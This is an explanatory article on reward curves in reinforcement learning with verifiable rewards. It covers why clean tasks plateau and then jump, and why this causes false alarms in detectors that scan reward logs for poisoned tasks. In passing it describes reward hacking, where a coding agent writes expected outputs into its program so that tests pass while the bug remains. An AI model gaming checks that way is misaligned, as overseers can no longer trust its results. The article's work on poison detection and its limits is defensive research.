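# Sudden jumps and long plateaus in clean reinforcement learning tasks, and the false alarms they cause in poison detection

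## What do reward curves measure, and what counts as a false alarm?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks scored by a program rather than a person. The model attempts a task many times, the program accepts or rejects each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make accepted attempts more likely. The first tasks were math problems with known answers and programming problems with tests, but companies now also train models this way on office work, such as filing reports or building spreadsheets. A reward curve plots the model's success on one or more tasks against training time. Engineers use these curves to see whether training is working. They could also search them for sabotage, since a task that someone has tampered with may produce an odd-looking curve. But some clean tasks also produce odd-looking curves, with the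 model failing for a long stretch and then mastering the task within a few training steps.

Laboratories get much of their training material from outside. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at start-ups and AI developers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and report that specialised firms sell tasks for roughly $200 to $2,000 each. They use "task" to mean a prompt plus a grader, the program that scores the attempt. The environment consists of the actions the model can take and the files or simulated software those actions affect. A clone of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly holds just one, because another copy of some code is easy to set up.

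### One task, sixteen attempts

In SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 tasks, the model must fix a bug in an open-source program. The environment holds the code as it was before the bug was fixed, and the prompt is the bug report. The grader is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the code and check its behaviour, and the model never sees them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the reward rule in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*. A patch earns 1 if every test passes, including both those that failed on the old code and those that already passed, and 0 otherwise. A patch that passes nine tests out of ten therefore earns 0, the same as an empty patch.

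The model now tries the task 16 times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used that number to train a reasoning model, and *SWE-MILE* (2026) used it to train software agents. Each attempt, called a rollout, starts from the same prompt, but the model chooses its words partly at random, so the 16 patches differ. If four of them pass, the pass rate is 4/16, or 25%.

DeepSeek then updated the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each rollout only with the others on the same prompt. If the group's rewards are r₁ to r₁₆, rollout i receives the "advantage"

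Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. With four passes the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the word sequences of the four passing rollouts more likely and those of the twelve failures less likely. A cap on the size of each change, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, keep a single batch from moving the model very far. A lone success among 16 attempts would get +3.87, against −0.26 for each of the fifteen failures.

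If none of the 16 rollouts passes, or all of them do, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, and that a prompt whose rollouts all receive the same reward contributes nothing to the update. When all 16 fail, their equal rewards don't show which rollouts came closer to passing. Buyers therefore tend to ask suppliers for tasks that the model solves at least occasionally.

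A task's reward curve plots its pass rate each time the task is repeated. Four properties of the curve matter when checking it for signs of trouble.

A pass rate measured over 16 rollouts can only move in steps of 6.25 percentage points, and chance affects it heavily. At a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error of a single reading is 12.5 points. A task that the model solves 2% of the time will still show 16 failures out of 16 on about 72% of visits (0.98^16), so a reading of zero does not mean that success is impossible.

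The reward curve for a single task may also have very few points. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of its model that learned by reinforcement alone, for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. That was 1.6 passes over the data, so most questions came up only once or twice. Zhang and colleagues made 2.5 passes over their 512 tasks. A detailed curve for each task requires either many more passes or separate test rollouts at regular intervals, and a monitor that works from ordinary training logs may have neither.

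A task's reward curve reflects everything the model has learned so far, including from other tasks. All tasks train the same weights, so the model can become able to solve a task while that task's own groups still contribute nothing to training.

Finally, the curve records the grader's scores, which may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues write that a pass rate shows whether a task yields reward, "not whether that reward is right". Mean reward can also differ from the share of correct answers because developers sometimes reward other things. DeepSeek gave equal weight to accuracy and to putting the reasoning and answer inside the required tags when it trained R1-Zero, so a model that learned only the format would have raised its mean reward.

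### Curves for a task, an environment and a run

The phrase "reward curve" can mean the curve for a single prompt, for all the tasks in an environment or for an entire training run, and the three can look quite different.

The best description of learning on single prompts comes from *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies mathematics problems. It reports that hard prompts often stay unsolved for many steps and then abruptly become solved. To date this change, it defines the time to first positive as the earliest training step at which an evaluation of the prompt contains at least one correct rollout, or infinity if none appears before training ends. A first success may not be a jump, since one correct rollout out of 64 would count, and the model may fail the same prompt at the next step.

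Reward curves averaged over many tasks tend to look smoother than those of single tasks. In *ProRL Agent* (2026), the mean reward of a model trained on science, technology, engineering and mathematics questions climbed steadily from about 0.2 to about 0.65 over 60 steps. That curve is equally consistent with every question slowly becoming easier and with individual questions flipping from failure to success at different times. For example, if an environment has 100 tasks, each task goes from never solved to always solved in a single step, and these flips are spread evenly over 100 steps, then the average rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, even though each task's pass rate is only ever 0 or 1. A monitor on each task would register 100 jumps that are not visible in the average.

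Averaging hides more when more tasks share an environment. The spreadsheet clone, with its hundreds of tasks, will usually give a smooth curve. When a coding environment holds only one task, the environment's curve is that task's curve, and the jump is fully visible. A detector that checks each environment separately could therefore raise more alarms on code than on office work, even if the tasks in both were equally sound and the model learned them in the same way.

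Curves for a whole run can also jump for innocent reasons. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Performance and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The cause was identifiable from the record of training settings, but not from the curve alone.

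### Why look for poison in a reward curve?

A poisoned task is one that somebody has deliberately altered so that training on it teaches the model something harmful. In NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, a group of national cyber-security agencies define data poisoning as malicious modification of data. They list low-quality data as a separate risk that is "not an intentional attack". Experiments in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) have shown that poisoning can work in verifiable-reward training.

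It is hard to defend against poisoned tasks by inspecting each one before use, because there are so many. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Reward logs, by contrast, already exist for every task the model has tried, and scanning them takes almost no effort. Because reward drives learning, it is reasonable to hope that whatever a poisoned task teaches will leave some trace in its reward curve.

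*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends algorithms that search training data for statistical outliers. It also gives a rule of thumb for telling an attack from natural drift in the data. Slow change in a system's performance is more likely to come from drift, while "abrupt and dramatic" change is more likely to come from an attack. The agencies wrote this rule for systems already in use, whose weights normally stay fixed between updates. During training, the weights change at every step, and Zhu and colleagues found abrupt change on ordinary, untampered mathematics problems. Applied to reward curves, the rule would wrongly flag those problems as likely attacks.

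### Clean, defective and poisoned tasks

When a monitor flags a task, the task may be poisoned. It may also be clean, with a sound prompt and grader but a reward curve that happens to look strange. Or it may be defective, meaning that it is broken but nobody intended harm.

Defective tasks are common. Zhang and colleagues had two families of AI models examine the hidden tests of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks, and found that 55% of the tasks had a test that rejected correct work. They counted an error only when the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the bug report. The figure depends on the models' judgement of what a bug report leaves open. When two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect test conditions without knowing the verdicts, both agreed on 33. The tasks also come from a single collection, mined automatically from public code. Anthropic's figure is lower but closer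 to commercial practice. During a freeze of roughly a month that began in April 2026, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. The problems it named ranged from broken tasks and misconfiguration to reward hacking (earning reward through a flaw without doing the intended work), but did not include sabotage.

A defective task can produce either of the shapes that a poison detector might pick out. Some defects keep the reward curve flat. In the sample of original tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for training, 74% of those that the untrained model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. One task went from zero passes in eight attempts to seven in eight after the researchers added one sentence to the bug report, stating a requirement the tests already enforced. Other defects can make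 the curve rise. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, a practitioner who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, describes a coding agent that discovers it can write the expected outputs directly into its program, so every test passes but the bug remains. The article also lists simulated customer databases that return stale records, and environments that fail to reset, so leftovers from one attempt affect the next attempt's reward.

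Whether the alarm on such a task was false depends on what the monitor is for. The flag is a mistake for a poison detector, because there is no attacker to find, but a success for quality control, because someone should repair or remove the task. Treating the two purposes as one causes two problems. A detector credited with a hit for every broken task will seem good at finding sabotage when it may never have found any. And if reviewers dismiss every flag that isn't an attack, broken tasks stay in training. Anthropic reports a case of the second problem, though not in a search for poison. Its reviewers dismissed some valid flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

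### Counting the alarms

Three rates describe how well a poison detector does. The detection rate, s, is the share of poisoned tasks that it flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of clean tasks that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that are in fact poisoned, and it is the figure that matters most to the person who has to investigate the alarms. (Zhang and colleagues use "false positive" for something else, a wrong patch that passes the tests. That is a grader's error about one rollout, where a detector's false positive is an error about a whole task.)

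Precision depends on the two other rates and on how common poison is. Let π be the poisoned share of N tasks. The detector flags πsN poisoned tasks and (1 − π)fN others, so

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

If poison is the only target, defective tasks count as clean, because nobody tampered with them, and f becomes a weighted average of two rates. If b is the defective share of the unpoisoned tasks, then f = (1 − b) × (the rate at which the detector flags sound tasks) + b × (the rate at which it flags defective ones). If defective tasks have stranger curves than sound ones, a careless supplier will raise f and lower precision without any change in the detector or any action by an attacker.

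By this formula, a detector that flags poisoned and unpoisoned tasks at the same rate (s = f) has precision π, which is no better than picking tasks at random. For more than half of its alarms to be correct, πs must exceed (1 − π)f. When poison is rare, 1 − π is close to one, so f must be smaller than roughly π, the share of tasks that are poisoned, even if the detector catches every poisoned task.

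## Why does a clean task stay near zero and then jump?

Ordinary learning can produce a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. A long task fails if any of its steps fails, so the model can improve a lot before its pass rate rises much. A model that almost never succeeds also has almost no successes to learn from. It may finally start solving a hard task because it has practiced on other, easier ones.

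### Many steps must all succeed

Suppose that a task takes L steps, that the model gets each step right with probability q, and that a single mistake ruins the attempt. The pass rate is then

p = q^L.

On a task that requires 50 correct steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right passes 0.5% of the time. At 99% it passes 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it passes 95% of the time. When the pass rate is 0.5%, a curve based on 16 rollouts usually shows zero, even though the model gets 90% of steps right.

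*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task a model can finish. A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the length rises to about 693 steps. The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

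These assumptions don't hold for real models. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words, then asked them to keep a running total as the words arrived one per turn. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but the probability that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn declined partly because the context grew longer, and partly because earlier errors in the context made new ones more likely. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reason in writing before they answer. If one mistake fails the task, only the growing length matters, and it makes long tasks even harder than q^L predicts from first-step accuracy. Earlier errors matter when the model can still recover, as coding agents often can by running the program, reading the error message and trying again. For these agents, L is closer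 to the number of steps at which a mistake would go unnoticed.

The formula explains the delay better than it explains the jump. If q starts at 50% and gains one percentage point every ten training steps, a 50-step task stays below a 10% pass rate for about 455 training steps, then goes from 10% to 90% in the next 43. If instead the error rate, 1 − q, starts at 50% and halves at regular intervals, the pass rate reaches 10% after three or four halvings and needs another four or five to reach 90%, which is too gradual to call a jump. So the shape of the curve depends on how q changes during training.

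### Is the jump an artefact of pass/fail scoring?

When q rises steadily and p jumps, one could argue that the scoring created the jump and that the model itself didn't change suddenly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear abruptly as models get larger. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two scoring methods. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first.

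Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy rose sharply at the larger model sizes when they scored whether the whole answer was right, but the same outputs improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens. With more test questions, they also found that small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic occasionally succeeded. They used the same q^L approximation and acknowledge that its assumption of independent errors is false.

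*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the limiting case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly but a benchmark reports only whether it has crossed a threshold. The reported result then jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. The text calls this discontinuity "a property of the measurement map, not necessarily of the mechanism".

Other evidence suggests that scoring can't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, and tested them on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability they gave to the correct option, and by the Brier score, which is based on squared error. All three scores began to improve only after the model's prediction error on text fell below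 a certain level, even though the last two are continuous. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but leave others. For example, the results of training runs that differ only in their random seed can fall into two separate clusters.

This debate is about pretraining, where researchers choose the score after training, so the choice doesn't affect what the model learned. In verifiable-reward training, the pass/fail score is also the training signal. If passes are rare, the model learns little, and q may stay flat too. A smoother score, such as the share of unit tests passed, could show whether the model is improving on a given task. If that share rises during the plateau, the model is making progress that the pass/fail score doesn't show. If it stays flat, the model is probably stuck. The pass/fail curve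 would be the same in both cases, so a detector that uses only the pass/fail log couldn't distinguish them.

### Rare successes teach slowly

A simplified calculation shows how strongly the speed of learning depends on the pass rate. Imagine a model with one adjustable number, θ, and one task, whose pass rate is the sigmoid function of θ:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

Very negative values of θ give a pass rate near 0, and large positive values give one near 1. We also assume that every update equals its average over infinitely many rollouts, so there is no sampling noise.

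Plain policy gradient, or REINFORCE, is the oldest and simplest algorithm of this family. It moves θ in the direction that raises expected reward, which here is just p. The slope of the sigmoid is dp/dθ = p(1 − p), so with learning rate η,

dθ/dt = η p(1 − p).

To find how fast the pass rate changes, multiply by the slope again:

dp/dt = η p²(1 − p)².

While p is small, this is close to ηp², and solving dp/dt = ηp² from a starting pass rate p₀ gives 1/p₀ − 1/p = ηt. The pass rate therefore stays near zero until t is close to 1/(ηp₀), which we call the escape time. A starting pass rate a hundred times lower makes the escape time a hundred times longer.

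GRPO divides by the reward's standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a pass/fail score. This enlarges its updates when success is rare. The pass rate then follows dp/dt = η p^(3/2)(1 − p)^(3/2), and the escape time falls to about 2/(η√p₀). An algorithm could also maximize log p instead of p. The slope of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p, which gives dp/dt = η p(1 − p)². The pass rate then grows exponentially at first, and the escape time is about ln(1/p₀)/η.

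| Update rule | Escape time | p₀ = 0.01 | p₀ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 1/(ηp₀) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 2/(η√p₀) | 20 | 200 |
| Gradient of log p | ln(1/p₀)/η | 5 | 9 |

The last two columns are in units of 1/η. Engineers would tune the learning rate separately for each rule, so how the times grow as p₀ shrinks is more informative than comparing times within one column.

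In the same equations, plain policy gradient starting from a pass rate of 0.01% takes about 9,900 units of time to reach 1%, then about 110 to go from 1% to 50%. GRPO takes about 180 units for the first stage and 20 for the second. The log p rule takes about 5 and 6, so it has no long plateau. In this model, the plateau and the jump come from the same feedback loop, in which success produces the signal that makes further success more likely.

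Published analyses agree with these equations. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that REINFORCE does gradient ascent on p, GRPO on roughly the arcsine of √p, and a method that trains only on correct answers on roughly log p. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same law for GRPO with a perfect grader, and its exact solution reaches a 50% pass rate at almost exactly 200 units when p₀ is 0.0001. If p₀ is exactly zero, the model stays there because it has no success to reinforce. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) had already given the squared form for plain policy gradient. It also found no plateaus in a supervised version of the same small problem, where the model sees the correct answer every time. The difference comes from the extra factor of p, which arises because a reinforcement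 learner must produce its own examples of success.

### What changes with sixteen rollouts

The escape times of 200 and 9 are too optimistic for real training because they assume unlimited rollouts. At a pass rate of 0.0001, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success only about once in 625 visits, and the other groups provide no signal for rescaling to amplify.

Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for groups of limited size, which lets us recompute the escape times. With 16 rollouts, the extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes stops growing at √15 (about 3.87), which is the advantage of a lone success in the group. Escaping from a success rate of 0.0001 then takes about 2,600 units instead of the idealised 200. For the method that approximates log p, the weight stops growing at 16, and the escape time is about 625 instead of 9. Both times are again proportional to 1/p₀ once successes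 are much rarer than one in 16. GRPO therefore shortens the plateau by a constant factor, but a task with a tenth of the starting success rate still takes ten times longer to escape, which affects how heavy-tailed the waiting times are.

*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO as following a rescaled version of the ideal gradient, but only for groups that contain at least one success and one failure. Hardly any groups meet that condition on a task deep in its plateau, so a theory that covers only those groups won't explain why the task stays near zero.

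The toy model also leaves out GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO's pass rate converges to a fixed level above the reference model's. That level may be below 100%, so a clean task could jump and then settle at, say, 70%.

Grading errors lengthen the plateau further. Rad and colleagues extend their equation to a grader that makes random mistakes. If it rejects half of all correct attempts, the equation implies an escape time about 40% longer. Wrongly accepting 1% of incorrect attempts slows the escape more when success is very rare. From a starting success rate of 0.0001, the escape takes about five times as long, because the undeserved rewards inflate the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. These figures again assume unlimited rollouts. In their model, the task still reaches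 full accuracy as long as the grader accepts correct work more often than incorrect work. When they trained a small Qwen model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose when this condition held and fell when it was reversed. Errors in real graders are more harmful than these random ones, since a faulty unit test tends to reject the same correct solution every time.

An image classification experiment supports the general claim that rare success slows learning. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Ordinary supervised training improved steadily. Plain policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for the correct label, made no meaningful progress from its low starting pass rate, even with very many attempts per image. The paper's method, which averages over successful attempts and so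 approximates log p, came close to supervised training when it had enough attempts. The researchers also found that GRPO pushed the pass rates of individual prompts towards 0 and 1, while their method kept a broad spread. Changing the training algorithm may therefore change how many of a laboratory's clean tasks have extreme pass rates.

### Does a success reward the right steps?

A pass shows that the whole attempt worked, but not which steps made it work. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies this using the task-advantage ratio, which is the probability of passing if the model makes a particular choice at a given step, divided by the probability of passing if it doesn't. Training reinforces choices with a ratio above one and suppresses those below one.

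If the correct choice has a clear advantage at every step, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the number of steps. Without that advantage, learning can take exponentially long, or the model can settle on a wrong method that sometimes passes. The starting model also matters, because a correct early step helps little if the model then gets the later ones wrong.

The proof assumes that the model retries each prompt until it succeeds, so it counts updates but not the failed attempts before each success. Those failed attempts are the main obstacle in the q^L case, where a pass requires every step to be right. A success then always reinforces the right steps, but successes may be very rare. A model that gets each step right half the time would pass a 50-step task about once in 10^15 attempts. If it trained only on that task, it would in practice never see a reward.

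### Easier tasks prepare harder ones

Models sometimes learn a task that they could not have learned by training on it alone, because training on other tasks improves skills that the tasks share. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how this happens. In a normal curriculum, someone arranges the training material from easy to hard. In the paper's theory, this order emerges from a random mixture of tasks because the easy ones produce a usable signal first.

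The task they study is like following a list of directions. The model starts in one of d possible states and receives L instructions, each of which moves it from any state to another. It must apply them in order, and it earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the correct state and 0 otherwise. The model is a single-layer transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. One part of it can already carry out any single instruction almost perfectly, and the researchers keep that part fixed. They train only the attention, which selects the instruction to read next. At the start of training, attention is spread evenly over the whole list.

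When plain policy gradient trains the model on one length at a time, the model can learn lists up to some constant length C. For lists longer than 2C, the reward starts at the level of random guessing and the training signal is exponentially small in the list length L. Supervised training on every intermediate state avoids this problem because the model can start learning before it gets a whole list right.

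Huang and colleagues then train on a mixture of lengths, starting from C, with each about R times as long as the one before. They call a length "visible" when its expected reward first reaches 0.01, and "mastered" when it reaches 0.99. The plateau is the time between one length being mastered and the next becoming visible, and the jump is the time a length takes to go from visible to mastered.

Theorem 5.1 covers mixtures with large gaps, where R grows with the number of states d. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it gives

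plateau ≈ (L_max/η) × d^(C−1), and jump ≤ (L_max/η) × L_next,

where L_max is the longest length in the mixture and L_next is the length that the model is about to learn. As d grows, the plateau becomes enormous compared with the jump.

In Theorem 5.2 the gaps are small: R is at least 2 but stays below a fixed constant. The plateau is now at most about

(L_max/η) × d^(RC/(C+R) − 1).

If C is 10 and R is 2, for instance, the exponent of d falls from 9 to about 0.7. The bound on the jump does not change. Small gaps in difficulty shorten the plateau, but performance at each length may still rise steeply once it becomes visible.

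In the proof, both results follow from the size of the training signal. For a list of length L, the signal is proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ), where Δ is close to the probability of getting a single step right. This is the q^L formula with an extra factor that shrinks as the model nears perfection. Long lists contribute almost nothing while Δ^L is tiny, and short lists contribute less once the model has mastered them. With large gaps, the short lists are almost finished before the long ones begin to contribute. Training then progresses slowly on the small signal left from the short lists, whose reward curves are already flat at the top. The attention keeps sharpening during this time, but the reward doesn't reflect it until the model can begin to solve the longer list. With small gaps, the next length starts to contribute while the previous one still provides a useful signal, so progress continues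 from one length to the next.

Huang and colleagues compare the plateau and jump to grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen examples rises suddenly long after it has learned its training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes similar hidden progress in grokking. A network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) gradually built the internal structure it needed, before its accuracy on unseen examples rose.

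### Tests on short lists and long multiplication

The researchers first tested the theory on a small network with 96 states, built to match it. Trained on one length at a time, the network learned lists of 5 instructions, but its reward on lists of 15 and 45 stayed almost flat. When they mixed lengths 5, 15 and 45, the network learned the shorter lists first and then the longer ones. When they mixed only 5 and 35, reward on the longer lists stayed near zero until training ended. That run shows the plateau the theory predicts for a large gap in length, but not the jump after it.

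They then trained two language models with GRPO to multiply pairs of N-digit numbers, using 8 rollouts per prompt and 1,000 updates. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learned three-digit and four-digit multiplication separately, reaching over 90% accuracy within 100 updates. When trained only on five-digit problems, it scored zero for all 1,000 updates. The larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned four-, five- and six-digit multiplication separately, so whether a clean task stays at zero can depend on the model. Its skill also carried over to problems of three to nine digits.

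The small-gap mixtures contained every length from 3 to 9 digits for the smaller model, and 4, 6 and 10 digits for the larger one. The large-gap mixtures contained 3, 6 and 9 digits for the smaller model, and 4, 10 and 18 for the larger one. With small gaps, each length began to improve rapidly shortly after the previous one had improved substantially, and the hardest reached a non-trivial accuracy. With large gaps, the middle length plateaued for a long time, and accuracy on the hardest stayed at zero throughout. A gap in digits can understate the gap in work, because schoolbook multiplication of N-digit numbers takes N² single-digit products. Going from 4 to 10 digits therefore multiplies the work by about six.

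These results fit the theory, but they can't confirm it in detail. A thousand updates are too few to tell whether accuracy at a length that stayed at zero would eventually have jumped. The researchers averaged accuracy over 200 problems of each length every 25 updates, so the curves don't show how accuracy on individual problems changed. The theorems describe what happens as the number of states grows without limit, and they don't give the ratio at which a real mixture would switch from a smooth relay to long plateaus.

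The one-layer model also leaves out much of what makes real tasks hard. Its tasks differ in difficulty only by length, and it can perform every basic operation from the start. A coding agent may fail because it has never used a certain library, and practice on shorter tasks may not fix that. Huang and colleagues say that hard problems may require rarer skills or come from very different contexts, and that their analysis doesn't cover planning or search. The DELTA experiments, described in the next section, found plateaus and jumps on programming tasks.

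Sharing weights can also work against a task. In the small problems that Schaul and colleagues studied, two tasks shared a parameter and pulled it in opposite directions. When one task was ahead, its larger updates could stall or even reverse the other's progress. The second task began to improve only after the first was nearly solved, and by then its pass rate was so low that it improved very slowly. With eight competing tasks, training went through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the last. These models were tiny, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to language models. But the same interference is a problem for any detector that expects a clean task to have one characteristic curve, since adding or removing other tasks can change when the task jumps, or whether it jumps at all.

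## How often do clean tasks jump, stall or relapse in measured training runs?

Researchers have recorded large jumps on clean tasks, mostly tasks they designed or selected because the model could not solve them. The changes are smaller on ordinary mathematics and programming problems. On many of these, the model alternates between no success and occasional success, and it comes close to mastering few of the problems that start at zero.

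### A family of puzzles that jumped together

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built DELTA, described in *RL Grokking Recipe*, a collection of programming problems grouped into families that share a solution method. Several families come from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers rewrote the game as a small new programming language, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. In the HAS family, a program must accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

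The researchers then trained the model on 742 HAS puzzles, with 48 puzzles per step and 16 rollouts per puzzle. Plain GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress because there was no success to reinforce. Next they gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. The model improved at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. So they used partial credit only as a warm-up and switched back to the pass/fail reward. The full-pass rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%.

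Each step produced 768 programs, so even a full-pass rate of 0.5% would have meant about four complete solutions per step. The model could have learned from those few successes, but they would hardly have shown up in the log of any one puzzle. Each puzzle came up about 29 times during the plateau, and most of those scores would have been 0 out of 16.

The published curve is an average over the family, but here it also limits what individual puzzles could have done. While the average was below 1%, at most 2% of the puzzles could have had a pass rate above 50%, yet soon afterwards nearly all of them did. Almost every puzzle must therefore have jumped in the same short stretch of training, and a detector tracking each one separately could have raised hundreds of alarms at about the same time.

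Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in three other set-ups. Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, jumped on HAS too. Qwen3-4B-Instruct jumped on REGEX, a Manufactoria family about matching colour patterns. It also jumped on BouncingSim, where the model writes a program that simulates balls bouncing inside polygons. Its full-pass rate on BouncingSim stayed near zero for a long time, then rose to about 70% around step 200.

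Training on BouncingSim used the ordinary pass/fail reward from the start, since the model could already solve a few of the basic problems. A jump can therefore happen without the special warm-up. The training set held 6,000 problems, so by step 200 each had come up only once or twice. The jump was obvious in the average, but a single problem's log would have had too few points to show it.

### The same puzzles can produce other curves

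In one experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced the warm-up with practice on related puzzles. The model first learned some basic families, then either REGEX or COMPR, a family about reading the tape as a binary number. REGEX and COMPR are about equally difficult. After REGEX, the model mastered HAS almost completely, while after COMPR its pass rate on HAS stayed low. The result depended on which skill the model had practised, whereas the theory of Huang and colleagues explains plateaus by gaps in length.

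When the researchers saved successful programs and mixed them back into later groups, the jump came earlier but the climb after it was slower. Showing the model its failed test cases also made the jump come earlier, but somewhat reduced stability.

The REGEX family produced three different curves. In the run with a jump, the pass rate later collapsed when training continued past mastery. In a separate comparison, training on the pass/fail reward alone led to slow improvement with occasional setbacks, while adding a 100-step warm-up made improvement faster and steadier. All the puzzles were clean, and the differences came from the training procedure.

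Some task families never jumped during training. On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, while the full-pass rate stayed at zero. A longer run might have ended differently.

DELTA shows that jumps happen on clean tasks, but not how common they are. The researchers looked for puzzles that the model failed, trained on one narrow type at a time, and listed a single random seed in their settings. They also expect a large mixed pool to behave differently, because the model would encounter and solve any one hard problem less often.

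### First successes on ordinary problems

Zhu and colleagues counted much smaller events in a more typical pool. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on the same 1,024 mathematics prompts and found the step at which the model solved the most prompts for the first time. They then reran training twice from that checkpoint with identical weights, optimizer state, data order and settings, so only the random sampling of rollouts differed.

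Each prompt was tested with 64 rollouts and counted as negative if all 64 failed or positive if at least one passed. In one continuation, 120 prompts went from negative at the starting checkpoint to positive later in the replay, and 116 went from positive to negative. In the other continuation, the counts were about 118 and 103. All four figures are averages over three runs.

These transitions are far from mastery, since one success in 64 rollouts is a pass rate of 1.6%. A prompt can also go from no successes to one, or back, without any change in the model. A prompt whose true pass rate stays at 1% will show no success in 64 rollouts about 53% of the time, so roughly one pair of readings in four will look like a first success and another one in four like a relapse. Chance alone would make the two kinds of transition about equally common, and they nearly were, with a net gain of four prompts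 out of 1,024 in one continuation and 15 in the other. The researchers also chose the starting point because first successes peaked there, so the counts are higher than a typical step would give.

They don't report how many of the 1,024 prompts were negative at the start, so we can't calculate a rate for the unsolved ones. We can for two smaller experiments. Of the 696 prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had not solved at a shared checkpoint, an average of 14.9% gained a success across five continuations. Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on 512 programming problems with eight rollouts each, and about 13% of the unsolved problems gained a success from one step to the next (83 of 633 observations).

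The programming counts also show that some problems relapsed. At the first step, 153 problems had no success. Twenty of them gained one, which would have left 133, but at the next step 155 had none, so 22 problems must have gone from some success back to none. The same subtraction gives 27 and 19 relapses for the following two steps. The number of problems without a success did not shrink, even though about one in eight of them gained one at every step.

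A detector that treats the first success as a jump would therefore respond mostly to problems the model can barely solve. It will raise far fewer such alarms if it requires the pass rate to stay high for several readings.

### A weak sign that a first success is near

Since the reward log shows only zeros until a first success, Zhu and colleagues searched the failed attempts themselves for a sign that one was near. Before each token, a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The entropy of these probabilities, H, is low when one token dominates and high when many are plausible. Its exponential, exp(H), is roughly the number of tokens still in serious contention. The researchers computed it from the 20 most probable tokens at each position and then took the ratio

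d = (mean of exp(H) over the first 20% of the response) / (mean of exp(H) over the whole response).

A value above 1 means the uncertainty is concentrated at the beginning. Failed attempts tended to have higher values on prompts that were later solved than on prompts that remained unsolved. One possible explanation is that a model that varies how it begins may find an approach that works, while a model that always starts in the same wrong way will not. The researchers similarly argue that failures with high early uncertainty are easier to redirect. Their training method, based on this idea, penalized such failures more heavily and produced first successes sooner on several sets of competition problems.

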